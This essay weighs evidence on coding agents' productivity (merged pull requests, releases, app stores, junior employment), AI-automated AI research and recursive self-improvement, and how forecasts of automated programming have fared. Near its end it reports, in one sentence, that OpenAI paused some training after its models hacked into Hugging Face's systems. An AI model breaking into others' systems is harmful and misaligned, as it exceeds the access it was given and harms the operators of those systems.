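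Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), at METR, calculated what the rise would imply for a researcher's total output. Although coding is only part of the job, all of his models imply that coding agents more than double that output. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026.

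Some of the additional code is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have spent that long on it, but the software now fails less often.

### Code merged

The best evidence from inside an ordinary company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. Productivity meant merged pull requests per engineer per month, and the company paid for AI tools with no usage limits.

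The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their estimates cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, including 113 who never used AI tools. The others started at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's output before and after starting. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a busy season.

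The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes that the researchers couldn't attribute to AI. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at the April 2026 level of use, raised the number of pull requests by 46%. Averaged over all the months after a developer started using AI, the estimated increase ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

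The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra work was also cheap, at roughly $45 for each additional pull request, based on a rise in Claude Code spending from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

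Reviewers had more trouble keeping up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. They describe the share that the company merged as essentially flat, which is generous, since it fell from 91% to 85% and the unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%. Neither measure would detect working code that will be hard to change later.

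The company's experience resembles a threshold effect. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose to about 90%, with the fastest rise after Opus 4.5 came out. Output per developer grew more gradually, reaching 1.5 times the earlier level three months after a developer started using AI and double the earlier level after nine months.

The researchers tried to measure the effect of each new model but couldn't, because a made-up release in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so a release at any point during that rise would seem to have caused what followed.

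They advise readers to treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have both an unlimited AI budget and so much new code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers who worked on large, old projects.

### Software released

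Developers still have to turn merged code into a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. The researchers identified AI users from Microsoft's records and from traces in public projects, such as a file of instructions for Claude Code. They matched each user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many might have been using AI privately.

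They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, with agents that work under a programmer's supervision. The next table shows the rise in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after people started using the tool. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Most that unlimited code could add |
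|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | no limit |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

The last column comes from their model of software production, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by G, output at the next is multiplied by (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3). The numbers 0.75 and −3 come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. If G is infinite, the first term disappears and the multiplier is 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Even unlimited code would therefore raise the number of changed files by only 59%, because someone still has to fit the code together. Repeating the calculation for the later stages gives a gain of only 9% in releases.

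The model is crude, and some of the autocomplete results are slightly above its limits. It also assumes that people don't use the time they save to work on the later stages. But supervised agents exceeded the limits by a wide margin, so they must do more than write lines of code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that each generation of tools has moved the bottleneck closer to the finished product.

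In the study, autocomplete and supervised agents together raised commits by 145% (36% from autocomplete and 109% from supervised agents) and releases by 30%. People often quote the rise in coding activity as 180%, but that figure includes another 34% from agents that work alone. The 30% leaves those agents out because they can't publish a release.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, not a rise in total code. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. This matters because AI helped less active developers most. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

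The estimate for releases has the opposite weakness. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they started using AI, so it misses anyone who published their first release with an agent's help. It also counts releases without measuring what is in them. A project that publishes a new version every month would show no gain even if each version contained three times as many improvements.

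The study contains some of the best evidence for the engineers' view of Opus 4.5. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits settled during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Gradual learning doesn't easily explain this pattern, and neither does the Christmas holiday, because the data end on 22 December.

Because of that date, the rise is also based on about four weeks of data. It is a rise in commits, which are much closer to writing code than to finishing a product. The data show that early users did more with Claude Code after the release. A threshold effect would produce the same rise, as with Lütke's record at Shopify.

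### Software used

App stores show whether more software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues counted each month's new apps and measured how much people used them in their first three months.

| Store | New apps per month, before | New apps per month, spring 2026 | Early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 | Flat |
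| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, didn't accelerate. Elsewhere, the acceleration broadly coincided with the spread of coding agents, though Chrome's growth had already picked up in 2024.

Many of the new apps have hardly any users. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

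More new apps may be finding a small audience than before, though each competes for the same limited attention. The researchers' conclusion that the additional apps aren't giving people better matches for their tastes is therefore too strong. If Apple's store gains 100,000 new apps a month and 14% of them reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps. At the earlier rate of 21%, the busiest earlier months, with 50,000 new apps, would have produced only 10,500.

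Much of the software that engineers describe also never reaches an app store. Ashworth built his lighting program for an audience of three. The study leaves out business and internal software, which can be very valuable even if nobody downloads it. Flat downloads are good evidence that AI hasn't yet produced many popular new apps, but weak evidence about its value to people who build their own tools.

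### Review, coordination, demand or delay?

Code review is the best-documented reason for the gap between code and finished software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. Both companies responded by letting AI review code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. If AI can safely take over more of the checking, review will delay software less.

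Coordination probably matters too, though neither study measures it directly. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, which need less communication, and more effort on the last stages of a project. The engineers Ball met, who finish two weeks' work in a day and then wait for instructions, also have a coordination problem.

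Lack of demand would explain the app store results better than review does. Developers finished and published the additional apps, but people have limited time to find and use them, and faster review wouldn't change that. Lack of demand is a weaker explanation for why releases rose only slightly, because a developer can publish a new version whether or not anyone wants it.

Delay could explain part of every gap. Users take time to find an app, and developers need several rounds of feedback to improve it. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data from after agents became widely available, so they can't tell whether the new apps are poor, whether users haven't found them yet, or both.

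These explanations have different implications for AGI. An AI that matched skilled people across most intellectual work could review code, coordinate a project and test a product, so bottlenecks at those stages partly reflect what today's agents can't do. They also reflect habit and caution, since the company with the doubling target handed much of its code review to AI without a rise in the share of changes it had to undo. Lack of demand is almost no evidence about capability, because people have limited time to use apps no matter how well AI can program.

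### Employment

If agents had already made many programmers unnecessary, payroll records should show it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

They do find that in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

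The 19% figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young programmers lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment grew from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones. Exposed jobs also include work such as customer service, so the figure isn't specific to software.

When the first version of the study came out in August 2025, critics offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), although the study's methods were meant to control for other economic shocks. A general hiring freeze would hurt young applicants most, because people who already have jobs can keep them. But it would explain the gap only if it were worse in the occupations exposed to AI, which is possible because higher interest rates can hit technology companies especially hard.

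The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to coding agents. A review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. Programmers then had AI autocomplete, which raised software releases by only about 10%. Either employers cut junior hiring in anticipation of better AI, or something else caused at least the early part of the decline.

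The gap has also widened steadily since August 2025. A sudden loss of jobs after Opus 4.5 should have made it widen faster from the winter onward. But employers take months to change hiring plans, so data up to June 2026 can't rule out a later effect.

### When should larger effects appear?

Engineers who expect AGI soon can reply that large economic effects always lag behind new technology, and computers are a good precedent. Firms invested heavily in them from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only after those firms reorganised their work and trained their staff. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

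The company that He and colleagues studied gives some idea of how long the delay might be now. Its developers doubled their output about nine months after they started using AI. A similar company that started in January 2026 would reach that point around October, after the data in all these studies end. Both sides should therefore have expected roughly the modest results seen up to spring 2026. These results are evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced most of the work of making software, but only weak evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2028.

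The two sides should expect different results in 2027. If delay is the main reason for the small gains, developers who adopted agents in 2025 should be the first to publish many more releases, and the apps from that period should gradually find users. Companies that adopted agents later should see the same changes within about a year. If the later stages of the work are the limit, the amount of code and the number of pull requests will keep rising, but early adopters' releases will stay only 20% to 30% above their old level. After two years with agents, delay would no longer convincingly explain such a small gain.

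## Does skill at programming lead to AGI?

Writing most of a company's code does not make an agent AGI, so the engineers' forecasts also depend on an assumption about how skill at programming would lead to other abilities. Some expect what models learn from programming to carry over to law, medicine, management and science. Others expect coding agents to speed up AI research until it produces models that can do everything else.

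The two routes need different evidence. If models became excellent programmers but remained mediocre lawyers, that would suggest the first route doesn't work, but the second still could.

### Work that a computer can check

Dario Amodei defended the first route in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was 90% confident that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for something like AGI. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He expected AI to handle programming from start to finish within only one or two years.

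The distinction matters because, as Kahn argued, companies can most easily train models on work that a computer can check. So the first route depends on whether training on such work also makes a model better at work that a computer can't check. Amodei told Patel that this was already happening to a substantial degree, though he gave no measurements in that exchange.

Amodei cites the early GPT models as a precedent. OpenAI trained the first one mostly on fiction, and it was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks nobody had trained it for. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

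That precedent supports training on a broad mix of material rather than on programming in particular. The first GPT stayed narrow until OpenAI added other kinds of text. By the same logic, a model trained mainly on code would stay narrow until its developer added other kinds of work. Amodei may well be right that a wide mixture of tasks produces general ability, but an engineer who watches a model get better at programming sees progress on only one part of that mixture.

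Patel argued that people don't need a special course for every program they use, so if companies have to build training exercises for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing, the models may lack whatever lets people learn on the job. He loosely attributed this objection to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that the exercises aren't meant to cover every skill, just as training on text was never meant to cover every sentence.

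His answer is coherent but hard to check from outside. A company would build a wide range of exercises whether it had to teach each skill separately or wanted general ability, and its models would get better at office work either way. A cleaner test would be to train a model on programming alone and then measure how well it does legal or medical work. Opus 4.5's good results on GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, can't replace that test, because Anthropic doesn't train its models only on code.

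*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, makes a different case for optimism, arguing that more work is verifiable than it seems if you include the parts of a task and how they fit together. For instance, a computer can check the orbit, fuel budget and mass limit in a plan for a Mars mission, though it can't so easily check whether the mission is worth flying or whether the planners forgot something.

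### Two sceptics

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argued in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that making existing kinds of model larger would not be enough for human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs an internal model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on that idea.

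If he's right, success at programming is weak evidence of general intelligence, because nearly everything an agent needs to know about a program is text it can read and run. The growth in METR's time horizons shows that language models can plan over many steps. But METR's tasks also take place inside a computer, so they hardly test his claim about the wider world.

Andrej Karpathy's objections were more specific, and he has withdrawn one of them. In the October 2025 interview in which he called agents' output "slop", he said that models couldn't keep learning from experience and weren't good enough at using computers. He thought programming suited them unusually well because it consists of text and programmers already have tools that display every change, while people revising slides with an agent have nothing comparable. He had also found agents poor at writing code unlike anything people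 had written before, which is a serious weakness in AI research.

By February 2026 he had changed his mind about coding agents, but that doesn't refute his point that programming is a special case. Later in 2026 he released Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model. The agent is doing a kind of research, but its goal is fixed and a computer scores every attempt.

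### Good engineering, bad research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a score. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

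The agents ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments on specialised chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from one bug in the harness, they solved every technical problem without help. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

The agents' first ideas were good, and similar to those the authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on the question about tables tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

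Lack of time doesn't explain this, although the authors had worked on their questions for months. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and their own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiment.

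This result bears on Amodei's distinction in two ways. The agents could do the checkable parts of the project and still produce a bad paper, so splitting a task into checkable pieces isn't always enough. But if an AI reviewer can reliably recognise bad research, a company could use its verdicts as rewards in training, which would make research partly checkable. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their reviewer has that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

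Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in similar ways, so a fault in one harness is unlikely to explain the failures. Stronger models have come out since.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of getting at least a "weak accept". So these AI researchers had underestimated the agents' engineering, though most had correctly expected the research to fall short.

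### Evidence for better judgement

Anthropic reports a much more successful project from April 2026, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents designed their own experiments and reached 97%, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

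In this project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a common problem with methods developed to maximise one score.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than what the researcher had done in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

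Anthropic had picked moments when the human went wrong, so those figures don't describe research decisions in general. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one research decision in ten is a wrong turn, a model with both of these rates would make the better suggestion in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%, of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on the moments when researchers went wrong, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

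There is also evidence of progress on open-ended engineering. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded in 76% of the company's staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Without being told where to look, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. The company says this would normally take a person two to three days. However, Claude could confirm its answer by changing the setting and seeing whether the crashes stopped.

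Models are clearly getting better at tasks with vague instructions, as long as the outcome shows whether they have succeeded. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for tasks where an expert has to judge the finished work. METR's November 2026 update also supports this, since models still struggled to design useful tests of AI systems.

Anthropic answers this for the second route by arguing that breakthroughs in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents could then speed up AI research enormously even if they never became good at choosing problems. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score.

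### How much AI research agents already do

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

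Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company accepts that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for lenient ratings alone to explain. But the 26% figure can't be compared with other companies' figures, and outsiders can't check it.

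Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster the work gets done, because the same share is compatible with different speedups. Suppose the percentages describe how staff used to divide their time: 26% on tasks that Claude now leads, 64% on tasks it now collaborates on, and 10% on the rest. If the first group now takes no human time and nothing else has changed, the staff work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If collaboration also halves the time for the second group, they work 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, times as fast.

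OpenAI made a similar claim earlier that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such a system is a useful assistant, but it is far from the independent researcher that the second route needs.

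The most striking figure comes from a test Anthropic gives each new model. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing certain checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

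In a footnote, Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because that figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows that Claude now achieves far more at this kind of task than a skilled person does in a working day. The task is also ideal for an agent, because the goal is a single number and little is lost when an attempt fails.

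All these measurements come from companies that sell the models, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both like to be seen as leaders in automating research. Anthropic's overall assessment is more modest than its individual figures. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic says that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

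### From faster researchers to faster progress

Staff can report being four times as productive, as they did with Mythos Preview, even though research is less than twice as fast, mainly because they have to test all their extra ideas on the same chips.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Assume that the speed of progress varies as research labour to the power *a*, so that

speed of progress = (research labour)^*a*

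If *a* were 1, four times the labour would bring four times the progress, while if it were 0, extra labour would bring no extra progress. The formula is only an illustration, and the two estimates below may not rely on it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that four times the labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That gives *a* = ln 1.75 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.40. The same essay quotes Anthropic's view that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times the labour. That gives *a* = ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19.

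| Research labour | Progress if *a* = 0.40 (Greenblatt) | Progress if *a* = 0.19 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 40 times | 4.4 times | 2 times |

Greenblatt doesn't accept that Anthropic's researchers are four times as productive. He estimates 1.6 times, which Todd converts to progress about 1.2 times as fast. The formula gives the same answer when *a* is 0.40, so the two estimates attributed to Greenblatt are consistent. The disagreement over the researchers' productivity matters about as much as the disagreement over *a*, because both values of *a* give a small gain with 1.6 times the labour and a noticeable one with four times.

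Companies' spending provides a rough independent check on *a*. If a company divides its budget sensibly between researchers and computing, adding 1% more of either should have an effect proportional to its share of the spending. Researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training a model, according to one 2024 estimate. If *a* is one third, four times the labour makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is between the values in the two columns.

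If AGI would take 12 years without any help from AI, and AI makes researchers work four times as fast, the formula gives about 7 years with Greenblatt's value of *a* and 9 with Anthropic's. An engineer who simply divided the 12 years by four would expect AGI in 3. The speed-ups from the formula can't be applied directly to a forecast based on recent trends, because those trends already include the help that AI has given so far. If help from AI has made recent progress 1.2 times as fast, and this rises to 1.75, progress would speed up by a further factor of 1.75 ÷ 1.2, which is less than 1.5.

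The formula probably overestimates very large gains. It implies that a company with enough researchers could make progress as fast as it liked on a fixed number of chips, but some experiments have to run at full size, and more thinking can't replace them. However, *a* could also rise if agents learn to choose experiments so well that a company needs fewer of them.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

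So far, each gain in productivity has been treated as a single boost. The second route usually assumes a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which produces still better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. Their argument has three steps.

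1. Better training methods make a model more capable with the same computing power. In Epoch's data, about 15% more effective computing power goes with one more point on the ECI.
2. Improvements get harder to find. Research effort and the efficiency of training have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that effort has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep the pace steady.
3. So after each gain of one ECI point from better methods, a company needs about 15% more research effort to keep up the same pace. If the improved model itself supplies more than that, progress speeds up. If it supplies less, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

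To estimate how much models raise productivity, Cunningham and colleagues take Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and assume no gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, well short of 15%. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

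The 9% is probably too high. Staff reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, which scores about 3 points above Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index. Spreading the gain over 19 points lowers the figure to under 8%. More importantly, the fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research effort also includes computing power. If we use Greenblatt's 1.75 instead of 4 as the gain in overall effort, the figure falls below 4%.

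The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still tripled, each unit of effort has achieved about twice as much as they assume, and the threshold drops to between 7% and 8%, which is below their estimate of 9%.

The index gives some reason to prefer the lower estimate of efficiency gains. At their conversion rate, a threefold gain adds about 7 ECI points a year, and training runs that grow four to five times a year add another 9 or 10. The total of 16 or 17 is close to the 14 to 16 points a year that models have gained. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring the total to about 25. So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining now, but how far it falls short depends on rough estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues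 expect the productivity gain per point to rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The speed of the feedback loop matters as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between improving a model and research becoming more productive as a result. A company has to train, test and deploy a model before its researchers benefit, and part of the gain may be lost in the process. If the delay is long, even a strong loop could take years to speed up research visibly.

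The closest thing to a direct test is Naam's comparison of OpenAI's real research tasks with METR's trend, which found much slower growth on the real tasks. If AI were already accelerating its own development in a runaway loop, those tasks should show it first. The data are too limited to settle the question, but they count against the idea that an intelligence explosion has begun.

The loop might also speed up and then stall. Suppose that half the cost of training comes from a process that agents can improve and half from one that they can't. Making the first process 3 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.5 times as efficient. Making it 52 times as efficient makes training just under 2 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that process could raise the figure above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call a speed-up that then stalls a growth spurt. They expect agents to help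 most where results are easy to verify, so a large gain on an optimisation test may be followed by a much smaller gain in the finished model.

Companies and governments can interrupt the loop too. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

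AGI could still arrive soon without a self-sustaining loop. The 15% threshold applies only if the number of people and chips stays fixed, but companies keep adding both. Each new model also brings in revenue that pays for more computing power. An engineer can therefore expect fast progress to continue without believing in an explosion, but anyone who bases a forecast on steady progress can't also rely on an explosion to make up for delays.

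The larger difficulty is that the second route raises the same question as the first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. Agents could keep getting better at making training efficient, and the resulting models could improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work that can't be checked automatically.

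Faster research might solve that problem, for example by producing a method that lets models learn on the job from a few examples, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. The NeurIPS experiment is a reason to agree with them, because its agents gave up too early on open-ended research problems, and finding a new way to learn is that kind of problem.

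## How have forecasts of automated programming and AGI turned out so far?

Automation of programming has so far come more slowly than Anthropic's leaders and engineers predicted. Independent experts, however, have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Many predictions from both groups were so loosely worded that people still argue over whether they came true.

### Predictions with a deadline

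The best-known dated predictions about programmers' work come from Anthropic:

| Who and when | Forecast | Window | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10 March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry and for Anthropic as a whole, right for some teams |
| Amodei, same day | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not reached on average, even at Anthropic |
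| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, but well behind schedule |
| Adam Wolff, November 2025 | Software engineering could be done | First half of 2026 | Wrong on most readings |
| Amodei, 20 January 2026 | AI doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work "end to end" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not reached by September, open until 20 January |

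Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, according to the transcript of the March 2025 event, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The 90% forecast was clearly wrong for the software industry, since Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The news site HNGN puts the share at other software companies between 25% and 40% but doesn't name its source.

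A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Even there, AI wrote only about half of the merged code a month after the deadline, by Redwood Research's estimate, and a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists mostly reported that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

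Later accounts have also made the forecast easier to meet. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but eleven months had passed. HNGN moves the deadline to the end of 2025 and changes the figure to "up to 90 per cent", which even a 10% share would satisfy. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, eight months after the original deadline, was more than 80%.

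One miss like this is only modest evidence against a forecaster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research interprets Amodei's forecast as a chance of about 65% by September 2025, which leaves 35% for a later date. A sceptic who had given 80% to a later date would have put about 2.3 times as much probability on what happened (80 ÷ 35). Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 70 to 30. Greenblatt puts his own advantage over Amodei at a little over one "bit", or a ratio slightly above 2.

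Amodei complains that people misunderstood his forecast that AI would write 90% of code to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He has a point, because he had said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what to build, design it and judge whether it was secure. He told Patel that there are several milestones between the two. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It then does 90% of engineers' present tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and later all of them. Demand for engineers might fall by 90% only after that, since they could move on to new work. A correct forecast about lines of code would therefore be weak evidence of when engineers will lose their jobs.

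Adam Wolff, an engineer at Anthropic, made his prediction when Opus 4.5 came out. He also expected people to soon stop checking AI-written code, just as they don't check compiler output. That hadn't happened by the end of June 2026. Anthropic still described human review as a bottleneck, and it reported that Claude had failed in about a quarter of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded three days after the deadline, Wiblin (2026) says that the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, but software projects usually take far longer. Wolff was right only if "done" means that some engineers no longer type code.

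Amodei's January 2026 forecast is harder to grade because he hedged it. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away". HNGN quotes part of the same answer but claims he "did not frame his remarks as speculation". About three weeks later, he told Patel that AI would do end-to-end coding in one or two years, so the earliest date in his second forecast is roughly the latest date in his first.

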